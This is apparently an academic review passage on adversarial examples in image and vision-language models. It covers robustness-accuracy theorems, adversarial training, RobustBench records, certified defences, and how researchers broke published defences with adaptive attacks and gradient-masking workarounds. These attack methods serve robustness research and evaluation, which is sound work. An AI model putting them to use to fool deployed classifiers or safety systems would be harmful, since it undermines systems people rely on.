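If some useful features are non-robust, a network that ignores them may lose accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this loss is unavoidable for one artificial kind of data. Each input has a label $y$, equally often +1 and −1, and consists of $d+1$ numbers:

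$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}, \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

The first number is reliable but imperfect, and a small perturbation cannot change its sign. Each of the others is nearly useless alone, because its mean η is tiny compared with its standard deviation of 1. But they are independent, so their average is very informative. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An attacker limited to L∞ perturbations of up to 0.06 can shift every weak number by $2\eta$ towards the wrong label, and the average's sign then matches the true label only 0.13% of the time.

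The theorem covers every possible classifier for this data. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and the attacker's budget is at least $2\eta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The bound holds because the attacker can make an input statistically identical to a natural input from the other class. Suppose the label is +1, the first number is +1, and the attacker has shifted all the weak numbers. The result looks like a natural input with label −1 whose first number happens to be wrong, so no classifier can get both right. With $p = 0.95$, the attacked inputs are 19 times as common as the natural ones they imitate, so each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points. That limit is 95% at a clean accuracy of 95%, 76% at 96% and 19% at 99%.

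More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself. But the result assumes that the robust feature is sometimes wrong and that the attacker can change the input enough to reverse the weak features. People seem to be a counterexample, since they appear to be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, and suggest that networks may be using brittle features that people ignore.

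Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) object in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that the attacked inputs are not proper adversarial examples. In their two-number version of the data, an input labelled +1 can already have −1 as its first number. If the attacker then reverses the second number, both indicate the label −1. In the numerical case above, the weak numbers together outweigh the first, so −1 is the most probable label for an attacked input even when the first number is right. Whether the classifier has made an error therefore depends on whether the true label is set by the statistics of the data or by a person who looks only at the first number.

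*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) examines whether real image data has this kind of overlap. If images from different categories are always more than $2\epsilon$ apart, perturbations of size up to $\epsilon$ cannot make them coincide, so a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. The paper finds no closer pairs in the benchmark test sets it measures, and concludes that the trade-off on image tasks is "not intrinsic".

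Ordinary training may still not find such a classifier. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task where one exists, but training with any standard loss function still produces an accurate but fragile one. So the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is best read as showing how data could force a trade-off. Evidence from benchmarks suggests that photographs mostly don't force one.

### Why nearly every point can lie near a mistake

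The geometric account does not depend on assumptions about features. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) developed it in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* using the simple task of deciding whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. But a gradient search along the surface of the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

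In high dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one places the poles. Suppose a network's mistakes cover 1% of the inner sphere. To keep them as far as possible from everything else, one would pack them into a round cap at one pole. Even this cap reaches almost to the equator, where nearly all the other points are. If μ is the share of points that a network gets wrong, $n$ the number of dimensions, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function, the greatest possible average distance to a mistake is about

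$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, this distance is 2.33 divided by 22.4, or 0.10. Doubling it would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to this limit, even though their designs differed greatly.

The bound assumes that the network makes some mistakes and that the data covers the sphere evenly. A simple network with quadratic units, given unlimited training data, learned the boundary perfectly and had no adversarial examples. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the bound to other distributions, but photographs may not follow any of them.

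Gilmer and colleagues tested how well the argument applies to the handwritten digits in MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the dataset but lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the digits. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was only 1.3, so the geometry of the digits does not account for most of the network's fragility.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a bound for pictures directly in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*. They treat a picture as a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, with one dimension per pixel value. Let $U_c$ be the highest density of category $c$ anywhere in the cube, where an even spread has density 1. If a classifier assigns at most half the cube to this category, then a random picture from it is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance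 ε, with probability at least

$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

For evenly spread pictures and ε = 1, this is 99.97%, however many pixels there are. But photographs occupy only a tiny part of the cube. If a CIFAR-10 category filled a smaller cube with sides half as long, $U_c$ would be $2^{3072}$, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18.4, or 85 brightness steps per value. Under the usual L∞ limit of 8/255, it guarantees nothing even for evenly spread pictures.

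Shafahi and colleagues also argue that the number of pixels is not the root cause of fragility. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and proved that the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the picture's side length. They then compared 56-by-56 digits, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have almost as many. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of the photographs. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

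Other researchers have tried to measure the limit on real pictures. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) uses the term *intrinsic robustness* for the highest robustness that any classifier could achieve on a data set. Mahloujifar and colleagues (2019) estimated it for MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, and in most settings found a large gap between this limit and the robustness of the best trained networks. For input changes of size 8/255, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) puts the limit on CIFAR-10 above 93.7%, whereas the leading network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The ideal classifier behind that estimate is built using the correct answers, so it may be impossible to find by training. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that a proper estimate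 must take the labels into account. Even so, these measurements make it unlikely that geometry alone explains why today's image classifiers are so fragile.

### What the theorems on random networks cover

Another group of theorems concerns untrained networks. The latest appeared in February in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026). A convolutional network applies the same small sets of weights at every position in a picture. "Most" in the title refers to networks with random weights, drawn from a standard distribution that programmers use to set them before training.

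The theorem concerns a fixed input with values between −1 and 1 and a network with random weights that chooses between two classes. With probability at least 95% over the weights, a single gradient step of bounded L2 length changes the network's answer. If most of the input's $N$ values are not close to zero, the step's length is at most of the order of $\|x\|/\sqrt{N}$, which is essentially the smallest possible. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, $\|x\|/\sqrt{N}$ is 1.8% of the input's L2 length. The bound multiplies this by a constant that depends on the network's depth and activation function. The theorem does not give the constant's value, so it does not establish whether a particular budget, such as 8/255, is enough to change the answer.

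The theorem also has several conditions:

- The depth is fixed, and the number of channels (values stored per position) does not grow too much from layer to layer.
- The activation function is smooth. This excludes the very common ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, but allows smooth versions of it.
- The input has many positions, and the number of channels, including the input's own, is at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions.

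A colour photograph has three channels at any size, so large enough photographs fail the last condition. Whether the theorem covers any ordinary colour photograph depends on constants that Daniely and Mehalel leave unspecified. An earlier theorem in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) does cover ReLU, but it allows larger perturbations and gives no method of finding them.

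Neither theorem applies to trained networks. The 2026 proof works because a random network's output is close to zero, while its gradient is not small and barely changes near the input, so a small change to the input is enough to push the output past zero. Training can change all of these properties. Daniely notes that other researchers have proved that adversarial examples exist in trained networks, but only in those with two layers. The random-network results do show that a network can be fragile before it has learned any concept, right or wrong.

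### What would separate the two views

The explanations based on non-robust features and on wrong concepts are partly compatible. A network that recognises ships by patterns nobody can see has arguably not learned what people mean by "ship", even if the patterns are real. They differ on whether adversarial perturbations contain evidence about the category. If they do, a new network should be able to learn to recognise real ships from them, as happened in the relabelling experiment. If a perturbation only moves a picture into a vast region that has nothing to do with ships, the new network should do no better than chance.

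Researchers could run the same test on the static that Salvatore and colleagues collected, which standard networks confidently label "cat", by training a new network on static labelled this way and testing it on photographs. Ilyas and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They altered random noise until a standard network's last hidden layer responded to the noise as it did to a real training picture, then gave the noise that picture's label. A new network trained on the altered noise got 45.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures right. At least some pictures that look meaningless to people therefore contain usable evidence about real objects. But Ilyas and colleagues matched their noise to the network's responses to particular photographs, so it could contain more information than static that a network merely labels with confidence.

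A second test would check whether robustness requires the network's categories to have fewer dimensions, as Salvatore and colleagues claim. Ilyas and colleagues have released a version of the CIFAR-10 training set with most of the non-robust features removed. Someone could train networks on it in the ordinary way and measure the dimension of their categories. If those networks were more robust than networks trained on the original set, but their categories had just as many dimensions, the claim would be wrong. If their categories had fewer dimensions as well, the result would be consistent with both explanations.

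## The view that better training will make networks robust

Estimates of the best possible robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 are well above what any trained network has reached. Ordinary training is not designed to close this gap, because it scores networks only on unaltered pictures. Optimists therefore attribute fragility to a badly chosen training goal, and expect networks to become robust once they are trained against an attacker.

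### Training against an attacker

*Adversarial training* perturbs the training pictures to make the network fail, then adjusts the weights so that it fails less. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that labelled pictures come from. The inner part is the loss on the most damaging version of a picture within the budget, and the outer part is the search for weights θ that make this loss small on average. If anyone could compute the maximum exactly, a small enough value would prove that no allowed perturbation of that picture fools the network. An attack gives only a lower bound on the maximum.

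*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical training step for CIFAR-10. The software draws a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 pictures and randomly perturbs each one's colour values by up to 8/255. It then runs ten steps of projected gradient descent, each moving every colour value by up to 2/255, while the weights stay fixed. Finally, it updates the weights once on the perturbed pictures. The update changes the network slightly, so the search for perturbations has to start again with the next batch.

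The loss in that last stage, called TRADES, adds the ordinary loss on the clean picture to a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed versions. A larger weight on the penalty favours robustness over clean accuracy.

The attack accounts for most of the cost. One forward pass computes the network's output for a picture. A backward pass costs about the same if it computes slopes for the picture alone, and about twice as much in ordinary training, so an ordinary training step costs roughly 3 forward passes. Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 for theirs:

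| Part of the training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, each with one forward and one backward pass | 20 |
| Output for the clean picture, which the attack needs for comparison | 1 |
| Outputs for the clean and perturbed pictures, for the loss | 2 |
| Slopes for the weights, from both pictures | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

That is nine times the computation of ordinary training. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, put the usual increase at five to ten times.

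Training takes less compute if the attack uses a single step. With a simpler loss this takes about 5 forward passes, but it can fail badly. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 12/255 had a clean accuracy of 80.23% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network resists the one-step attack used in training but nothing stronger, which is easy to miss because clean accuracy stays high.

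*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a one-step training method that collapsed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, it did not collapse in any of four runs and reached a robust accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of size 8/255, using a small network, ResNet-18. Only one method in that comparison did better, and it used several attack steps and several times as much computation.

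### Six years of records on CIFAR-10

RobustBench offers the best evidence for the optimists, because it runs the same set of four attacks, AutoAttack, on every entry. If a different attack does more damage, the leaderboard uses the lower score. These five entries, all at 8/255, show how far the field has come:

| Year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Main feature of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
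| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Additional unlabelled pictures |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | A larger network and additional pictures |
| 2023 | 70.69% | 93.25% | 50 million synthetic pictures |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic pictures |

Much of the gain came from more training data. A network with the same design as the 2020 network, but trained without the additional pictures, has a robust accuracy of only 57.14%. The 2019 network's design, WideResNet-28-10, reached 67.31% in 2023 when researchers trained it with 20 million synthetic pictures.

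Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, which counts against the view that the two must conflict on photographs. The 2024 network's clean accuracy is only 1.1 percentage points below that of the undefended network in the last row of the leaderboard. But it is about 6 points below that of the best undefended classifiers, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at nearly 100%.

Progress has also slowed. The first gain in the table, of 15 points, took about a year. The last two gains, of 5 and 3 points, took about four years in total, and the 2024 network still ranked first in the April 2026 copy.

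The pattern is similar on harder collections of photographs, but accuracy is lower. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues; copy of May 2026), the software package that accompanies the leaderboard, lists a best robust accuracy of 42.66% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten. Its best network for ImageNet has a clean accuracy of 78.62% and a robust accuracy of 59.68%, though at half the budget, 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger advance. Its very large classifier, trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of pictures from the web, beat the previous ImageNet record for L∞ perturbations by 11.4 points. The package's list does not include it.

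All these scores apply only to the kinds of perturbation used in training. Croce and colleagues tested three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 pictures with heavy simulated fog. The networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% of them correctly, while an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly. Fog is a bad case, though, and adversarial training does help on average across the kinds of simulated damage in the same collection.

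### What more computation would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether scale alone could close the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures. The pictures came from generators of seven quality levels, measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated pictures are statistically closer to real ones. With few exceptions, a network saw each picture only once.

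From more than 230 training runs they derived a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. $E$ is the loss that remains when $N$ and $D$ are both unlimited. $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the pictures. The loss is the TRADES loss, which combines clean and attacked performance. The formula, with its constants fitted to runs on four of the generators, also predicted the losses well for two others not used in the fitting.

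The formula also implied that the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more pictures. Its robust accuracy was 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher than the record holder's. They then used more computation to train the network that leads the table.

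The long-range forecast is much less encouraging. For pictures as good as real ones, the fitted floor on the loss, $E$, is 0.48, or 0.52 in a more elaborate version of the formula. At $10^{25}$ operations the two versions predict losses of 0.53 and 0.56, already close to their floors. Predicted accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human accuracy is also about 90%, because some attacked pictures no longer match their labels.

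Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. The record network took a little over $10^{21}$, so the target requires up to a billion times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that further progress needs more efficient training methods and better network designs.

The figure of $10^{30}$ operations is an extrapolation from much smaller training runs. By the study's formula for compute, the largest run used in the fit took about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, less than a billionth as many. A small error in an exponent would change the estimate a great deal. The fit also covers only one family of networks, one data set, one kind of perturbation and a fixed training method. The slow progress on the leaderboard since 2024 is consistent with the forecast, but it could also mean that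 nobody has chosen to spend more on a ten-category benchmark.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers a wider range of models, with 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4%. Some models trained on smaller but carefully selected datasets did better than others trained on far more data. These results also suggest that scale alone improves robustness slowly. But the attacks were black-box changes such as random perturbations, masks and shifts of style, which are much weaker than a gradient search, so the results cannot confirm or refute a ceiling at 90%.

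### Robust training for models that see and read

Even moderate robustness on CIFAR-10 takes so many resources that some researchers doubted anyone could make large general models robust. Work on models that combine vision and language has since gone better than those doubts suggested. CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text, can classify photographs "zero-shot", meaning without training on the labels in the test. One ordinary version classifies 76.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly this way, but 0% under attack at 4/255.

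Earlier attempts to harden CLIP briefly trained a finished model further on perturbed ImageNet pictures. One of these methods, FARE, reached 35.4% robust accuracy and 70.8% clean accuracy. In 2025, Wang and colleagues instead used adversarial training from the start, on DataComp-1B. To save computation, they began with small pictures and two attack steps, then moved to larger pictures and up to four steps. Their model reached 60.0% robust accuracy and 74.8% clean accuracy. It was also larger than the hardened models in the comparison and was trained on more data, so the difference may not be due entirely to the training method.

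Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested the same idea at the full 8/255 in LLaVA. This open model connects an image encoder, normally CLIP's, to a language model with 7 billion parameters, so that people can ask questions about a picture. Malik and colleagues scored its captions by their similarity to captions that people had written (the CIDEr score, where higher is better), and its answers to questions by accuracy:

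| Training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP encoder | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| CLIP encoder hardened with FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder with adversarial training from the start | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same encoder, plus adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
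| Ordinary CLIP encoder, plus adversarial training of LLaVA | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |

The bottom row suggests that adversarial training cannot simply be added at the end. When applied to a model with a fragile encoder, it lowered the clean scores and added no robustness. When Wang and colleagues tried this, their model "completely crashed". Developers who want a robust model of this kind would apparently have to train the encoder adversarially early on.

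Even the best model in the table loses more than half of its caption score under attack. Scores also depend on the strength of the attack. With the same budget, the encoder in the third row kept a caption score of 64.1 under a simpler attack and 41.6 under the stronger one.

The forecast of $10^{30}$ operations does not account for more efficient methods, which may reduce the computation needed. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found that updating a model's deep layers tends to harm both clean accuracy and robustness, and proposes a method called R-Adapt. Across 16 classification tests, R-Adapt improved on FARE by 10.8% in clean accuracy and 4.4% in robust accuracy, with 640 times fewer training images. However, FARE is well behind the best models, and the paper describes the loss of clean accuracy as a longstanding problem.

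### Proof in place of testing

All these robust accuracies depend on which attacks researchers happened to run, and many other defences have failed when re-tested. *Certified robustness* avoids this dependence by providing a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated size changes the model's answer.

For a small network, software can calculate limits on how far a small input change can move the output. RobustBench lists a five-layer network from 2020 for which such a calculation proves a robust accuracy of at least 32.24% at 8/255. Testing with AutoAttack shows that it is no more than 32.64%, so the true value is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, about what the network of Mądry and colleagues achieves under attack.

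*Randomized smoothing* works for networks of any size, because it needs only their answers. Croce and colleagues do not accept defences that use randomness on the leaderboard, since many of them merely make gradient attacks harder. They name the method that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019 as an exception because it comes with a proof. It adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer:

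$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \Pr\left[\hat{k}(x+\eta) = k\right], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the original network's answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value.

The guarantee comes from the overlap between two clouds of noisy pictures. An attacker who moves the picture by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely coincide, and so do the network's answers. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. In the worst case, a shift of L2 length $r$ lowers the first probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$ and raises the second to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$, where Φ is the normal distribution function. The answer cannot change before the two meet, which happens at the *certified radius*

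$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Suppose σ is 0.5, half the brightness range, and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Then $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 1.28, $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is −1.28, and the radius is about 0.64. The guarantee therefore does not cover a full 8/255 change to a CIFAR-10 picture, which has a length of 1.74. Under the worst-case formula, a change of that length could reduce the probability of the original answer from 90% to about 1.4%. An actual attack may do less damage, because the proof allows for the least favourable network possible.

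A radius of 0.64 covers changing every value by just under 3 brightness levels, or changing a single value by 64% of its range. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers less than half a brightness level per value, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

To certify a length of 1.74 with the same noise, the network would have to give the same answer for about 99.975% of the noisy copies. Software can only estimate that share by sampling, and even if every sample agreed, it would need about 27,000 samples per picture to establish the share with 99.9% confidence. Doubling the noise reduces the required share to about 96%, but the noise in each value is then typically as large as the whole brightness range, leaving little of the picture for the network to recognise.

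The certificate also does not guarantee that the answer is right. A smoothed classifier that labels a cat as a truck can have a large certified radius around its mistake. And an L2 radius is a poor measure of many changes that people hardly notice. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values substantially, so the L2 size of the change can far exceed 0.64 even though the picture looks the same.

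## The view that most reported progress does not survive testing

When a defence has no certificate, the evidence for it is that the attacks tried against it failed. Those attacks may have failed because the network is robust or because they were weak. Security researchers, including Nicholas Carlini, Anish Athalye and Florian Tramèr, have re-tested published defences for years and have usually found that the original attacks were weak. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes early work in which Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods that other researchers had proposed for detecting adversarial examples.

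### How a defence can hide the gradient

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. In *gradient masking*, a defence makes that gradient useless to an attacker without fixing the network's mistakes.

A simple multiplication can do this. Suppose a network with two categories gives a picture the scores 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 73% and 27%. Now multiply all the network's scores by 1,000. The highest score stays the highest for every possible picture, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the smaller probability is now about $e^{-1000}$, which a computer rounds to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the slopes of the usual loss as

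$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the score of category $i$, $p_i$ is its probability and $y$ is the correct label. With $p_y$ rounded to 1 and the other probability to 0, every slope is zero and the attack goes nowhere. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network with this problem. A gradient search on the usual loss left its accuracy at 79.67%, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, while a combination of attacks lowered it to 40.22%.

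*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways the design of a defence can cause masking, whether or not its developers intend it. An operation such as rounding changes its output only in jumps, so it has no useful slope. A defence that uses randomness gives a different slope each time, so one sample is a poor guide to the next. Some defences process a picture many times before classifying it, and over so many calculations the slopes can shrink to almost nothing or become enormous.

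Thermometer encoding illustrates the problem with jumps. Its developers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples, so they replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. For example, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, this appeared to give a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 against input changes of about 8/255.

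The developers' own results suggested that their white-box attack was too weak. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one, because an attacker who knows everything about a network can ignore that knowledge. Yet adversarial examples made on a different network did more damage, lowering accuracy to 67%. When Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the slopes, accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone gives about 50%, so adding the encoding had weakened the defence.

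They list other warning signs. A test is flawed if one large step does more damage than many small ones, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search misses. The test is also suspect if accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the picture without limit.

### Why the attack has to fit the defence

An *adaptive attack* is one that somebody designs after seeing the finished defence, using everything the threat model allows them to know. Attacks that predate the defence show only whether it stops people who haven't studied it. Testing with adaptive attacks is fair to defenders because they claim that no allowed perturbation will work, and a single one that does refutes them. Athalye and colleagues also kept to the threat model that each defence's developers had chosen. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable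 Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) links adaptive attacks to Kerckhoffs's principle, the security rule that a system's safety should not depend on keeping its design secret.

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge, and none came with a certificate. Seven relied on obscured gradients, and of these, six failed completely and one partly. The claims held for the other two, both forms of adversarial training.

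By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and broke them all. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks used no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

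One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to destroy the gradient. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can activate a different set of values and make the loss jump. Its developers claimed a robust accuracy of 50.0% for a network that also had adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the slopes over 20,000 random shifts of a picture, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

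Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. They claim only that the original tests were too weak to support the ideas, not that the ideas are worthless.

Such re-tests can be quick. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a keystroke-by-keystroke record of one that took two and a half hours from the first look at the code. The paper says this is typical, and calls it unfortunate that breaking a defence so rarely requires a new kind of attack, which would at least teach researchers something about adversarial examples.

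### What AutoAttack standardised

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that developers could test their models without an expert attacker. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that reduce their own step size when progress stalls. One of these uses a loss that divides one gap between scores by another, so multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the loss. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth makes random changes to the picture and keeps the ones that help, so it doesn't need a gradient.

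Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that use no randomness, and 48 of them had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. One network for handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero. But about half lost around 4 points or less. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the most robust networks in the comparison all used some form of adversarial training. A network trained with one variant of adversarial training still fell from 66.9% to 26.93%.

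AutoAttack can't replace an adaptive attack, because its settings are the same for every defence. Croce and Hein call it a "minimal test", and Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. For another network with k-Winners-Take-All, the developers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%. According to RobustBench, a heavier attack that restarted the random search thirty times lowered it further, to 7.40%.

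Newer entries on the same leaderboard have the same problem on a smaller scale. In three cases, researchers added a component to an adversarially trained network. Stable Neural ODE adds a block based on differential equations, and MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal values.

| Added component | Robust accuracy without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best known attack |
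|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse (2024), on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse (2024), on the record holder | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Each component seems to help under AutoAttack, but under stronger attacks each network scores lower than it did without the component. A network with MeanSparse would rank first if AutoAttack alone decided the ranking.

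### Faults in the attacks themselves

A test can also overstate robustness because of faulty software. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each the same number of passes through the network. They found five programming errors. For every picture, they recorded the smallest perturbation that any implementation had found, and treated these together as the best possible attack. They then scored each implementation by its "optimality":

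$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

Here ρ is the network's clean accuracy, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best possible attack leaves no correct answers. $A$ is the area under the implementation's curve of accuracy against budget, and $A^*$ is the same area for the best possible attack. An implementation scores 1 if it matches the best possible attack and 0 if it never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$.

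In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a follow-up by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), the self-adjusting gradient search that AutoAttack uses scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A developer who picked the weaker version in good faith would overstate a network's robustness, even without gradient masking. A perfect score means only that no other attack in the comparison did better.

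*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) suggests that a smooth, steady search by an attack doesn't prove that a network is robust. Durgule recorded each step of projected gradient descent attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracies showed much the same rise in loss and about equally steady slopes. The number of steps before the first wrong answer separated them better. This is light evidence, since it comes from one network design and one simple data set.

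### The gains that remain

The re-evaluations do not contradict the slow rise on RobustBench, because the record can rise even if most proposed defences fail, as long as a few work. The leaderboard ranks networks by their lowest known score, so a network with a false claim of robustness ends up near the bottom once somebody tests it properly. Four defences in the April 2026 copy have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, although all of them classify about 90% of clean pictures correctly.

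The methods behind that rise have also held up better than the added components. The leaderboard lists scores for eleven adversarially trained networks, nine of which also used extra or synthetic pictures, under AutoAttack combined with an additional attack. The additional attack lowered the scores by at most 0.13 points. The developers ran these attacks themselves, so this is weaker evidence than an outside attempt to break the networks would be. Still, the security researchers' criticism applies to most of the defences they examined and much less to the basic method of Mądry and colleagues.

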